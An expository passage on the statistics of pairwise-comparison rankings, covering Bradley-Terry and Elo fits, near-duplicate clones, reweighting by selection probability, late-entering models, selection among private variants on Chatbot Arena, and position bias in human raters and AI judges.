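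These cycles mostly cancelled out across instructions. When GPT-4-Turbo judged each pair of answers in both orders, Xu and colleagues found no cycle between whole models, so the 70% cycle above is much stronger than anything they observed at that level. The win rates were still inconsistent enough for the choice of baseline to matter. Comparing every pair of models and fitting Bradley-Terry raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 95.0% to 96.4%, and the number of model pairs in the opposite order from Arena's fell from 17 to 13 out of 190. This modest gain required about ten times as many comparisons between models. Xu and colleagues also propose an adaptive schedule that needs fewer comparisons and performs almost as well. It places a new model on a list of $M$ models by comparing it with about $\log_2 M$ opponents.

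Disagreement among raters can also cause misspecification, because people who each follow the Bradley-Terry model may not follow it as a group. How a training dataset is built can matter too. Pukdee and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry fits exactly if the preferred and rejected responses to each prompt come from two independent sources. They regard strong violations, such as creating the preferred response by editing the rejected one, as a warning that the model may not fit. This warning is weak because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, when there are only two possible responses, the preferred one completely determines the rejected one, yet Bradley-Terry fits perfectly.

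### Near-duplicates can change the winner

Adding items to a list changes the comparison distribution even if the software treats every pair equally. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, study datasets that contain near-duplicates, or clones, of the same response. A method is robust to clones if adding one barely changes the learned rewards. They prove that ordinary Bradley-Terry fitting with a penalty is not robust in this sense.

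Their example has three groups of raters with different tastes. Overall, A beats B 64% of the time, B beats C 64% of the time, and C beats A 55% of the time. A gets the highest score because it has the highest average win rate, 54% against B's 50%. If an exact copy of C is added and all pairs are compared equally often, B's average rises to 55% and A's falls to 51%, which puts B first. This happens because B beats C most of the time, while A loses to C most of the time. In the theorem's terms, the copy doubles the weight of the A–C and B–C pairs relative to A–B.

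Procaccia and colleagues produced the same reversal with text. They had GPT-4o-mini write descriptions of Paris that focused on food, art or romance, and then judge them as three types of visitor. A reward model trained on 1,000 comparisons gave descriptions of romance the highest average reward. They then generated a second dataset of the same size that added a fourth topic, restaurants, which largely duplicates food. The simulated visitors' tastes were the same, but descriptions of art now received the highest average reward.

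Their remedy gives each response $i$ a weight $w_i$, equal to the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the dataset. The fit multiplies the loss for each pair $(i, j)$ by $w_iw_j$. A clone takes most of its weight from the response it duplicates, so the two together count for about as much as the original did alone. In one illustration, three responses sit at corners of a square, with weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-duplicate beside the last one gives the two a combined weight of 0.42 and leaves the others at 0.34 and 0.24. In the Paris test, the average rewards for the three topics were roughly the same with and without the clones.

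This approach requires the analyst to decide how to measure the distance between two texts and what counts as the space of possible responses. For Paris, Procaccia and colleagues used a numerical representation of each text and took a high-dimensional cube as the space. Their proof also assumes that the data show the true win rate of every pair, but most training responses appear in only one comparison. They suggest grouping similar responses to get more comparisons per group. Their result establishes a weakness in the standard method, but they do not measure how common harmful clones are in real datasets.

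### Reweighting by selection probability

If the software chose some pairs more often than others, the analyst can compensate in the fit. *Chatbot Arena* did this in 2024, when the platform was concentrating votes on models of similar strength. It divided the loss on each vote by the probability of choosing that pair:

$$\text{minimise}\quad\sum_t \frac{1}{P(A_t)}\,\ell_t,$$

where $A_t$ is the pair in vote $t$, $P(A_t)$ is its selection probability and $\ell_t$ is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. A pair with a 1% chance of selection appears a tenth as often as one with a 10% chance, but each of its votes counts ten times as much. All pairs therefore have equal total weight in the long run. In the cycle with shares of 40%, 40% and 20%, each vote between C and A would count double, and the three scores would be equal again.

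With unlimited data, this reweighting gives the scores that equal sampling would have produced. It does not make the Bradley-Terry model correct, and it usually increases random error because a few votes on rare pairs get very large weights. If one of three pairs receives 1% of the votes and the other two split the rest evenly, then by a common rule of thumb, 1,000 reweighted votes give about as much information as 87 votes spread evenly across the pairs.

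The software has to record the selection probabilities as it goes, because an adaptive rule changes them after every vote. *Chatbot Arena*'s estimate of a single pair's win rate shows why they are useful. In each round, the pair contributes $1/P_t$ if it comes up and the first model wins, and 0 otherwise, where $P_t$ is the pair's selection probability in that round. If the true win rate is $q$, the expected contribution is

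$$P_t\times q\times\frac{1}{P_t}=q,$$

however earlier results affected $P_t$. The average over all rounds is therefore unbiased at any sample size. Without recorded probabilities, an analyst can weight pairs by how often they actually appeared. This also gives every pair equal weight, but it relies on each pair's ordinary win rate, which is biased in small samples when early results affect how many more comparisons the pair gets.

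If a pair has no chance of being selected, reweighting can't help, because there are no votes to reweight. The fit then averages only over the pairs that did appear. In the cycle without any comparisons between C and A, reweighting leaves the ranking at A, B, C. Arena's data has such gaps. Under the rules in its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, every battle includes at least one publicly available model, so two unreleased models never meet. Models that Arena retires also never meet those that arrive later. Arena's claim that its scores are unbiased can't hold for such pairs unless the Bradley-Terry model predicts their results correctly. The problem has to be fixed during collection, by giving every pair that matters some minimum chance of selection.

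The standard errors also need correcting, because the usual formula assumes that the Bradley-Terry model is true. *Chatbot Arena* used "sandwich" standard errors, which remain valid in large samples even when the model is false. These measure the uncertainty in the scores for the chosen distribution of comparisons, but not how much the scores would change under a different distribution.

In *Chatbot Arena*'s simulation, adaptive selection saved few votes for ranking. Random selection needed 54% more votes to estimate the table of pairwise win rates to a given precision, but only 5% more to estimate the scores (17,200 against 16,400). A saving of 5% hardly justifies making the scores depend on correct weights. Arena now selects most public models about equally often, but it still reweights votes. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which announced the software behind the current leaderboards, describes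 the reweighting as a way to treat models with fewer battles fairly.

### Which comparison distribution is the right one?

Analysts can reweight the data to match any comparison distribution that covers the same pairs, so they still have to choose one. *Chatbot Arena* weights every pair equally, which ranks models by average win rate. This ranking is easy to explain, but it depends on which other models are listed. If one company enters ten similar models, their shared strengths and weaknesses count ten times in every other model's score. Retiring older versions, as Arena does, reduces this problem.

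Equal weight seems right for a school assessment, which compares each pupil's essay with those of the whole year group. If thirty pupils write nearly the same essay, all thirty still belong in the comparison. For responses generated by a language model, the number of near-duplicates may be an accident of how the developer produced the dataset, so the weights of Procaccia and colleagues make more sense.

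Someone choosing between the two leading chatbots has little use for either average. With enough votes, the direct win rate between the two shows which one voters prefer, and it doesn't depend on the Bradley-Terry model. For reward models, Pukdee and colleagues recommend data that cover the comparisons the model will be used for, though these comparisons can change as training alters the responses.

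Since the data cannot determine which distribution is right, the people who run a ranking should state their choice and publish the pairwise win rates and the number of votes behind each. They can also refit the scores under two or three reasonable distributions. The choice hardly matters if the order stays the same, but if it changes, readers need to know which comparisons the published order favours. In a strong cycle, no choice of weights produces a ranking worth defending. Even the equal scores predict 50% for three pairs that each have a clear favourite, so it is better to publish the table of win rates.

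## What happens to items that enter late or leave early?

Raters can only compare items that are available at the same time, so the comparison distribution also depends on when each item arrives and leaves. A late essay or a newly released language model can get a misleading score for several reasons, which require different remedies.

| Cause | Effect on the score | What reduces it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
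| Starting rating that has not worn off | Stays too close to the starting value | More comparisons, larger steps or a joint fit | Follows from the Elo formula |
| Shrinkage from few comparisons | Stays too close to the middle of the list | More comparisons | Follows from the penalty |
| Weak links to older items | Uncertain relative to older items, in either direction | Comparisons between old and new items | Simulation only |
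| Change in prompts or opponents | Old and new items face different tests | Fresh comparisons of old items | Real data for the change in prompts, simulation for its effect on rankings |

### A starting rating that has not worn off

The Elo system gives every newcomer a rating before its first result. Suppose this rating is 200 points too low on the chess scale, and the newcomer meets correctly rated opponents of its own true strength. It wins half of its comparisons, but the Elo formula predicts only 24%. With $K=4$, each win adds 3.04 points and each loss subtracts 0.96, for an average gain of 1.04. When the rating is still $d$ points too low, the average gain is

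$$4\left(\frac12-\frac{1}{1+10^{d/400}}\right),$$

which shrinks as the rating improves. After 50 comparisons the newcomer is still about 150 points short. It is about 66 points short after 200 comparisons and 21 points short after 400.

A larger $K$ reduces the shortfall faster but makes the rating noisier. With $K=32$ the shortfall drops to about 21 points within 50 comparisons, but the rating then fluctuates around the true value with a standard deviation of about 53 points, compared with 19 for $K=4$. Glicko, a successor to Elo, avoids a fixed compromise between speed and noise by tracking each rating's uncertainty and moving uncertain ratings further.

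The starting rating matters less as an item gets more comparisons. *Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) analysed a Chatbot Arena dataset in which each of 57 models had between 954 and 30,416 comparisons. Even at $K=4$, a 200-point error in the starting rating shrinks to less than one point after 954 comparisons. A school essay with 20 comparisons would still be off by about 180 points. Arena removed the problem in 2023 by switching to a joint Bradley-Terry fit, which has no starting rating.

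### Shrinkage from few comparisons

Most joint fits include a penalty, which affects items with few comparisons the most. Suppose an item meets only average opponents, whose scores are zero, and the analyst adds a quarter of a win and a quarter of a loss to its record. With $w$ wins and $l$ losses, its score is

$$\ln\frac{w+\frac14}{l+\frac14}.$$

An item with 3 wins in 4 comparisons scores $\ln(3.25/1.25)=0.96$, while one with 300 wins in 400 scores 1.10, a difference of about 25 points on the chess scale despite identical win rates.

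Strong newcomers are not necessarily underrated on average. An item with a true 75% chance of winning wins all four comparisons 32% of the time, and its score is then 2.83. Its average score over all results is 1.24, which is higher than the true 1.10. With a penalty that adds one full win and one full loss, the average falls to 0.76. Both errors are small compared with the standard error of about 1.15 after four comparisons.

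An analyst can let the data determine how strong the penalty should be. Varin and Firth (2024), in *Tractable Ridge Regression for Paired Comparisons*, subtract $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i s_i^2$ from the log-likelihood, which pulls all scores towards zero. To choose $\lambda$, they look at every two comparisons that share an item. If items differ greatly in strength, an item that wins one comparison will usually win the other as well. With $c$ couples in which the shared item gets the same result twice and $d$ in which it gets different results, they calculate

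$$\tau=\frac{c-d}{c+d},\qquad \lambda=\frac{1-2\sin(\pi\tau/2)}{\sin(\pi\tau/2)}.$$

As $\tau$ approaches zero, $\lambda$ grows without limit and the scores shrink to the middle. At $\tau=1/3$ they do not shrink. The formula applies to Thurstone's model rather than Bradley-Terry.

In simulated tournaments with 20 items and about eight comparisons per item, scores fitted without a penalty predicted the remaining results worse than a forecast that ignored the items' strengths. The tuned penalty gave the best predictions in every setting, ahead of Firth's bias-reducing penalty. Some shrinkage therefore helps, but the middle of the list is a poor first guess when later items tend to be better, as new language models often are. A penalty centred there will keep a strong newcomer's score too low until it has enough comparisons.

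This hardly matters on Arena. The quarter-win penalty would change a model's score by about a hundredth of a point if the model won 60% of 4,255 votes, the number of votes Gemini 4 Carbon had in November 2026.

### Weak links to older items

A newcomer's position relative to items that left before it arrived can be uncertain even after thousands of comparisons. Suppose an analyst knows the score differences within an old group and within a new group almost exactly, but only 100 comparisons connect the groups. Even if all 100 are between equally strong items, the estimated gap between the groups has a standard error of 0.2, or 35 points. More comparisons within the new group won't reduce that error. With 10,000 connecting comparisons, it would be 3.5 points.

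*The Leaderboard Illusion* tested a more general version of this problem with seven simulated models, whose true ratings ranged from 1000 to 1450. When all pairs could meet, a fit to 2,000 comparisons recovered the correct order. When an artificial schedule restricted which pairs could meet, the fit put four of the seven models in the wrong places. The paper tested only one such schedule. It argues that removals could fragment Arena's comparison graph, but does not measure how well connected that graph is.

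### Sampling and removal on Chatbot Arena

Other parts of the audit use real data. Its authors work at several universities, a research institute and Cohere, an AI developer whose models compete on Arena. They assembled about 2 million battles and examined 243 public models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Between January and March 2025, they also collected 5,864 battles with a script that asked each anonymous model who had made it. This revealed private test models as well as public ones.

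For each developer, the audit reports the largest share of a day's collected battles that included any one of its models. This was 34% for both Google and OpenAI and 3.3% for Reka, a small developer. The comparison is rough, because each day's sample contained only 100 to 200 battles and a developer with more models has more chances of a high maximum. New models get extra battles, but this doesn't explain the gap, because OpenAI's figure comes from GPT-4.5 the day after its release and Reka's comes from an unreleased test version. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve users' experience. Its current policy is closer to equal selection.

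If the Bradley-Terry model is correct, unequal sampling mainly makes the scores of rarely shown models less precise. However, developers also receive the prompts that users send to their models and can use them to train later entrants. Of the prompts sent to Cohere's models in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025.

To see how much such data might help, the audit compared three versions of one model, trained with 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. On ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 Arena prompts, their win rates against Llama 3.1 8B were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9%. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, did not improve. Arena objects that an AI judge, rather than its human voters, scores ArenaHard. This is a fair reason to doubt the size of the effect, but the result still makes it plausible that experience on Arena helps a developer's next model.

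The audit reports that Arena had silently removed 205 of the 243 public models, although the official list of retired models had only 47 names. It counted a model as removed if it averaged ten or fewer battles between 3 March and 23 April 2025. The 205 appear to include officially retired models. The audit gives removal rates of 80% for the 119 proprietary models, 88% for the 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and 89% for the 41 fully open-source models. These rates account for all 205. Since 30% of the proprietary models were officially retired, the number removed without notice was probably nearer 170, which is still most of the public models.

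### When the prompts change

A retired model's results stay fixed while the prompts change. In the audit's data, the share of Arena prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Mathematics, coding and longer conversations also became more common.

The audit simulated the consequences with four models and two kinds of task. Model D wins 27% of its comparisons with randomly chosen opponents on the first task and 63% on the second. The first 1,000 battles came mostly from the first task, and the next 1,000 shifted towards the second. When D left halfway, the final order of all four models changed. D finished too low because it missed the prompts that suited it. Model B beats D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% on the second, so it finished too high because D's departure let it avoid most of those later losses. Model A finished too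 low because it beats D 80% of the time on the second task and missed those wins.

Few real models are likely to differ this sharply between tasks, so the simulation shows that a departure can reorder a list but not how often it does. In a milder case, suppose a model wins 50% of English comparisons and 60% of those in other languages. The measured change in the mix of languages would raise its overall win rate from 52.4% to 54.4%, or about 14 rating points. If the model had retired in 2023, it would miss that gain, which is about half the 26-point gap between first and tenth place in November 2026.

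The mix of prompts is still changing. The chat-session votes that Arena began counting in May 2026 tend to involve longer, harder prompts and more coding. Arena also planned to add chat-session votes from the previous two months, and warned that the scores of models active in that period might shift slightly. Models that left before then have no chat-session votes.

Opponents can also change. Tang and colleagues found that both matchmaking and players' skill shifted over time in real games. A language model with fixed weights doesn't improve, but the service behind its name can change. In August 2026, Arena updated the scores of two image models because they had previously run through another company's service.

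### Choosing the best of many private variants

A new model's score can also be too high because its developer chose to release it based on that score. Arena let developers test several unreleased variants and published a score only for the one they released. The audit identified 27 private variants from Meta before Llama 4's release in spring 2025, and ten from Google. According to the conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the developer with 27 variants released one that took second place.

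Chance alone gives the selected variant an advantage. With $n$ votes against equally strong opponents, the standard error of a score is $347/\sqrt n$ points, which is 6.3 points for 3,000 votes. The highest score among 50 identical variants would be about 14 points too high on average. The audit's formula,

$$\text{expected excess}\approx\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N},$$

gives 17.7 points for $N=50$ variants and a standard error of $\sigma=6.3$, because it is an approximation that overshoots at this size. Arena's own simulation, based on real votes, gave about 11 points. On the effect of pure luck, the two sides are therefore fairly close.

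Their main dispute is about variants that differ in strength. The audit simulated variants with an average score of 1200 and found that the best of 20 scored about 50 points above the average. Arena's technical response, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects to a plot that showed a gain of 100 points, arguing that the result depends on an arbitrary spread of scores and that the simulation mixes luck with real differences in strength.

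The second objection is correct and important. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants implies that their measured scores had a standard deviation of about 27 points. If each variant had 3,000 votes, only about 3 of the 50 points would be luck. The other 47 would be real strength, as Arena's voters judge it, and would not disappear with more votes. The released model's score would be a nearly correct estimate of its own strength.

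The comparison between developers would still be unfair. A developer that tests 20 variants can outrank a developer that submits only one, even if the second developer's models are better on average. Selection also favours whatever Arena's voters like, which may differ from what other users need. In April 2025, Arena said that Meta should have made clearer that its Llama 4 Maverick entry was a version customised for human preference (Willison, 2025). Arena then added the publicly downloadable version separately.

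The audit also tried private testing on Arena. It submitted two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, one of Cohere's models, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. As Arena pointed out, the margins of error overlap. Two identical models with margins of about ±21 would differ by at least 17 points roughly a quarter of the time, so the gap is unremarkable, but a provider that picks the better score benefits from such chance differences. Two different variants of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. This 38-point gap is harder to explain by chance, although the audit presents these scores as the extremes it obtained.

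### Arena's reply and rules

Arena replied that any developer could test several variants, subject to capacity, and that it would state this in its policy. It also promised to mark retired models more clearly. If a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, Arena would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 votes after release.

New votes reduce the excess because they played no part in the selection. If the earlier votes stay in the fit, an excess of 11 points after 3,000 votes falls to about 7 points after 2,000 new votes and to 1 point after 30,000. The threshold of more than ten variants is too lenient because, for identical variants, the best of ten has about two-thirds of the excess of the best of 50. Arena could remove the excess immediately by scoring a released model only on votes cast after the developer chose it. It made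 a similar restriction for other purposes in July 2026, when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards.

Willison criticised Arena's first response for not addressing the hidden scores of rejected variants. The audit recommends that Arena publish every tested variant's score permanently, and suggests limiting each developer to three variants at a time. Publishing at least the number of variants seems a modest request, since readers need that number to judge how selective the developer was. Arena's changelog now refers readers to a public list of retired models on GitHub. The changelog's entries for new models between May and October 2026 do not give the number of variants tested beforehand.

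### Sampling items by past success

Early results can also determine how often an item is compared again. Ahnert, Ferrara and Wagner (2024), in *Fair Pairs*, simulated two groups of equal true skill, with raters who undervalued one group. Their published version, *Fairness-Aware Ranking Recovery from Pairwise Comparisons* (2026), reports results after 500 rounds of comparisons. In each round, the program chose some individuals and paired them at random. It chose them purely at random, by taking three times as many from the undervalued group as from the other, or by giving those ranked highest so far a much higher chance of being chosen.

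Only selection by past success made the ranking clearly less accurate for the undervalued group than for the favoured group. Members of the favoured group reached the top more often, so they were compared more often and the program could place them more precisely. Taking more people from the undervalued group did not remove the raters' bias. It improved that group's representation near the top under two ranking methods, but partly by pushing its members towards both ends of the list.

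Ahnert and colleagues also used real judgments of which of two faces looked older. After correcting the labels and matching men and women by age, they had 4,806 photographs. Raters tended to see women as younger than men of the same age, and three standard ranking methods ranked women less accurately than men. The differences were much smaller than in the simulation, and the researchers could only resample existing comparisons, not collect new ones adaptively.

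A late entrant with a few unlucky losses faces a similar risk under such a rule, because it gets few further comparisons that could correct its position. This is an inference, because everyone in the simulation was available from the start and none of the ranking methods was an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit.

### Remedies

Anchor items are the most direct way to connect old and new items. They have well-established scores and stay available, so every new item can be compared with them. Pinning a retired model's score to a fixed number, as Arena did with Mixtral, sets the scale's zero point but adds no new connection between old and new items.

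Several anchors are safer than one. Suppose each anchor does unusually well or badly against new items, by an amount with a standard deviation of 0.1 in log-odds. With one anchor, this leaves an error of about 17 points in a new item's rating, however many votes the item collects. With eight anchors, the error is about 6 points. The anchors must also be strong enough. An anchor 400 points below a new item loses about ten comparisons out of eleven, and each comparison provides only a third as much information as one between equally rated items.

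As items improve, a fixed set of anchors will become too weak. A core linking set solves this by keeping a group of items in every collection period and replacing a few at a time. Comparing the core items with one another in each period also detects drift. If their win rates change while the items stay the same, the prompts or the raters have changed. Errors still accumulate across periods. If each step between periods adds an independent standard error of 0.1, nine steps give a standard error of 0.3, or 52 points.

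The audit recommends retiring the lowest-scoring 30% of models within each group (proprietary, open-weight and open-source). This would spread removals more evenly across the groups, but it doesn't guarantee links between model generations unless some of the surviving older models are still compared with new ones.

For essays and other texts, a program can estimate a starting score from the text itself. If this estimate has a standard error of 1, it provides as much information as four even comparisons. This helps at first, but any systematic error in the estimates continues to affect the scores as comparisons accumulate. If the program underrates short essays by 1, a fit that includes its estimates will still score them about 0.17 too low after 20 even comparisons. If the analyst wrongly assumes a standard error of 0.5, the error will be 0.44. It is safer to use the estimates only to choose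 the first opponents, then fit the scores by maximum likelihood from the judgments alone. A Bayesian fit would have to include the estimates, because they influenced the pairing.

Choosing a new item's first opponents at random protects it from being judged on one or two early results. The length of this phase should be fixed in advance so that an unlucky start cannot end it early. Random pairing loses little information when items are fairly close in quality. If true scores have a standard deviation of 1, twenty random comparisons provide about as much information as 14 even matches. The random opponents should include older items, or the phase will not strengthen weak links between older and newer items.

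Refitting scores to all the data whenever new results arrive removes the influence of starting ratings and lets later results correct earlier scores. If new votes show that a retired model's former opponents were stronger than they seemed, its score rises too. But refitting does not guarantee better predictions. When Daynauth and colleagues predicted held-out Arena results, Elo had an F1 score (a measure of correct predictions that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.90, and Bradley-Terry had 0.82. Both scored 0.87 on a dataset with almost equal numbers of comparisons per model. The researchers attribute the gap on Arena data to the strongest models having too few losses, but this is doubtful because their main example, GPT-4 Turbo, had 3,979. Bradley-Terry did better than Elo at preserving the order of sets of three models, 77% against 68%.

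Refitting the scores cannot show how a retired model would perform on prompts it never received. If the model is still available, the operators can bring it back for a few hundred comparisons with current models. If it isn't, they should list its score separately with the date of its last comparison.

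## How does the order of presentation distort scores?

Software that chooses the next pair also decides which item the rater sees first, or on the left. Raters often favour one position regardless of quality, which is called a position effect. If an item appears in the favoured position more often than its opponents do, this effect inflates its score.

The Bradley-Terry model can represent the effect with one extra number, the order term $b$. Roger Davidson and Robert Beaver published this extension in 1977, and Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, apply it to AI judges, with a separate order term for each judge. When item $i$ appears first and item $j$ second, the log-odds that $i$ wins are

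$$s_i - s_j + b,$$

and when they trade places the log-odds are $s_i - s_j - b$. A positive $b$ favours the first place and a negative $b$ the second. If raters choose the first of two equally good items 60% of the time, then $b=\ln 1.5\approx 0.41$.

Suppose items A and B are equally good, raters have this 60% preference for the first place, and A appears first in 80% of the comparisons. A then wins

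$$0.8\times 0.6+0.2\times 0.4=0.56$$

of them. A fit without an order term puts A ahead by $\ln(0.56/0.44)=0.24$, or 42 points on the chess scale, which is more than the gap between first and tenth place on Arena's list. More votes do not reduce this error. After 1,000 comparisons the standard error is about 0.06, so the false gap looks well established. With the same raters, an item that appears first just 54% of the time gains between 5 and 6 points.

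A constant order term matters most in close pairs. With $b=0.41$, moving an item from first to second place lowers its chance of beating an equal opponent from 60% to 40%. An item that would otherwise win 90% of the time drops only from 93% to 86%. Adaptive selection favors close pairs, so it collects the comparisons most sensitive to order. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) also reports that position effects in AI judges are strongest when responses are close in quality.

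### Schedules that tie an item's place to its history

A program can accidentally create an imbalance by listing each pair in order of entry date, which always puts the newcomer second. If judges pick the first of two equally good items 60% of the time, a newcomer that is as good as its opponents wins 40% of its comparisons, and its score is 70 points too low.

Showing the higher-scoring item first is worse, because the item that gets ahead then has an advantage that helps it stay ahead. Suppose two equally good items start with equal scores. After the first comparison, the leader always appears first, which gives it a 60% chance of winning each later comparison, so its lead tends to grow. With unlimited data, one item ends up with 60% of the wins and a score 0.41 above the other's, and early luck decides which one. Under a fair schedule, the effect of an early lucky win would fade.

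An item's score can be wrong even if it appears first and second equally often, because its opponents' scores may be wrong. Suppose raters compare four equally good essays, with A before B, B before C, and C before D. B and C each appear once first and once second, but the fit puts each essay 0.41 above the next, and so A 1.22 above D. Adding a comparison with D before A removes the error, since every essay then wins half of its comparisons on average. In Whitehouse and Pollitt's geography trial, the second essay of each pair became the first of the next, so nearly every appearance in one position was matched by one in the other, and the position effect should have largely cancelled.

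Randomizing the order for every comparison breaks the link between the order and the items' scores and entry dates. Counterbalancing goes further by showing each pair equally often in each order.

### Position effects in people

Measured position effects in people range from almost zero to very large. Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) found the largest in *Copilot Arena*, a programming tool that shows two code suggestions, one above the other. Users accept the upper suggestion with a single key and the lower one with a two-key combination. Although the tool randomised the order, users accepted the upper suggestion 86% of the time.

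Chi and colleagues checked whether users were choosing the upper suggestion by reflex. Users took a median of 6 seconds to accept the upper suggestion and 9 seconds to accept the lower one, so most did not accept immediately. They may still have stopped reading when the upper suggestion seemed good enough. For this reason, *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) reuses only the votes for the lower suggestion.

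People who compare answers in chat-style tasks show much smaller effects. In the randomised data behind *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), they chose the second response almost exactly half the time. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) found a slight lean towards the second response, which annotators preferred in 41.6% of tasks, compared with 36.5% for the first. The paper acknowledges that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. Annotators' helpfulness ratings fit that explanation, because they favoured the second response by a similar margin (39.3% to 33.9%), but the order could have influenced those ratings too.

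*PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual evaluation, repeated 10% of its comparisons with the options swapped. People gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time on average.

Some workers favor the left item and others the right, so averaging across workers can hide their biases. *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators* (2016) flags 6 of 346 crowd workers who judged which of two texts was harder to read. One chose the left text 19 times out of 22, and another chose the right text 19 times out of 23. In a set of image comparisons, one worker chose the left side all 96 times. Some of the flags are based on little evidence. One flagged worker had made only five choices, all for the left, and an unbiased worker would choose the same side all five times about one time in 16.

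### Position effects in AI judges

On the same randomised data in which people favoured neither position, all three AI judges tested in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* favoured the second response, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it more than 60% of the time. In *PerSo* (2026), a test of social judgment, 12 of 15 models chose the first option between 45% and 58% of the time, while the other three chose the second 60% to 65.5% of the time. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first response on 21 of 29 questions. GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which is compatible with chance.

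A judge can choose the first and second positions equally often overall and still reverse many verdicts when the order is swapped. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four AI judges compare summaries of 200 science articles in both orders. When the judges had to pick a winner, they chose the same position both times in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt. This figure combines a preference for one position with random inconsistency, because a judge that tossed a coin would choose the same position twice in half of all pairs. Researchers can isolate the preference by subtracting the share of pairs in which the judge chose the second position twice from the share in which it chose the first position twice.

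When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 was 52 times as likely to choose the first position twice as to choose the second position twice, which gives a lean of about 0.51. When the article came after the summaries, it favoured the second position by 3.6 to 1. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. An order term estimated with one prompt layout can therefore have the wrong sign for another.

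Zarei and colleagues let the judge declare a tie and had it assess the summaries criterion by criterion before deciding. Together, these changes reduced the disagreement between its verdicts under different presentation orders by 44% to 65%. These figures measure a judge's consistency and don't show whether it agrees with people.

The effect also varies widely between tasks. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed 27 runs in which older models chose between two texts. Depending on the run, the models chose the first text 11% to 92% of the time, and in the median run, order decided 40% of the items. GPT-3.5 chose the first text 11% of the time in one run and 49% in another run of the same test on the same day.

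All the judges named here are older than the models that led Arena's list in November 2026, so users of newer judges should measure the effect themselves.

### Why balancing the order is not a complete cure

The usual remedy for AI judges is swap-and-average, in which the judge compares each pair in both orders and the analyst averages the two results. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* does this with the models' choice probabilities. Two equally good items then tie, whichever position the judge favours. However, *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that averaging also makes the judge appear less responsive to quality.

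Let $x$ be the amount by which one response is better than the other, and let $\gamma$ be the judge's sensitivity, meaning how strongly its log-odds respond to that difference. With $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ as before, the better response wins with probability $\sigma(\gamma x+b)$ when it appears first and $\sigma(\gamma x-b)$ when it appears second. The average over both orders is

$$m(x)=\tfrac12\big[\sigma(\gamma x+b)+\sigma(\gamma x-b)\big].$$

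When a judge compares equally good responses, let $D$ be the share of verdicts for the response shown first minus the share for the one shown second. The response shown first then wins with probability $\sigma(b)=(1+D)/2$, and the one shown second wins with probability $(1-D)/2$.

The slope of the logistic curve is $p(1-p)$. At $x=0$, both terms in the average therefore have the same slope, and so does $m$:

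$$m'(0)=\gamma\cdot\frac{1+D}{2}\cdot\frac{1-D}{2}=\frac{\gamma\,(1-D^2)}{4}.$$

Without a position effect, the slope would be $\gamma/4$. For responses of similar quality, the averaged verdicts therefore look like those of an unbiased judge with sensitivity $\gamma(1-D^2)$. A judge that picks the first of two equal responses 90% of the time has $D=0.8$ and keeps only 36% of its sensitivity, because its preference for the first position is so strong that a small difference in quality rarely changes its verdict.

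| First response wins between equals | $D$ | Sensitivity left after averaging | Comparisons needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.2 | 96% | 1.04 times as many |
| 75% | 0.5 | 75% | 1.3 times |
| 86% | 0.72 | 48% | 2.1 times |
| 90% | 0.8 | 36% | 2.8 times |
| 95% | 0.9 | 19% | 5.3 times |

The last column is calculated from the information in a comparison, which is also $p(1-p)$. Including the order term in the fit corrects the scale but cannot recover the lost information, so a strongly biased judge must still make more comparisons.

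Averaging over both orders shrinks large gaps proportionally less than small ones. If all gaps shrank by the same factor, a ranking based on one judge would be unaffected. With $D=0.8$ and $\gamma=1$, averaging turns a true gap of 2 into 0.93 and a gap of 4 into 2.56. Suppose A is 2 above B and B is 2 above C. After averaging, A is ahead of C by 1.87 if we add the two steps, but by 2.56 if we compare A and C directly. No set of Bradley-Terry scores can match all three results. Cai and colleagues show that the Bradley-Terry model is generally misspecified in this way for order-averaged data. The fitted scores therefore depend on which pairs the judge compared, even with unlimited and perfectly balanced data.

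With several judges, the flattening makes a judge with a strong position effect look insensitive to quality. An analyst who weights judges by their sensitivity would then give that judge less weight.

### Tests of the correction

Liu and colleagues reanalysed 65,208 AI judgments from four datasets. In the largest, which has 18 judges, they estimated the position effects and the models' scores from 594 questions. They then used 198 other questions to estimate each judge's sensitivity twice, with and without the order term. For 15 judges, the ratio of the two estimates closely followed $1-D^2$, averaging 1.03 times the predicted value, with a correlation of 0.99 between the logarithms of the observed and predicted ratios. The other three judges, whose position effects were the strongest ($D$ of 0.90 or more), had zero or undefined ratios, so the formula remains untested where it predicts the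 greatest loss.

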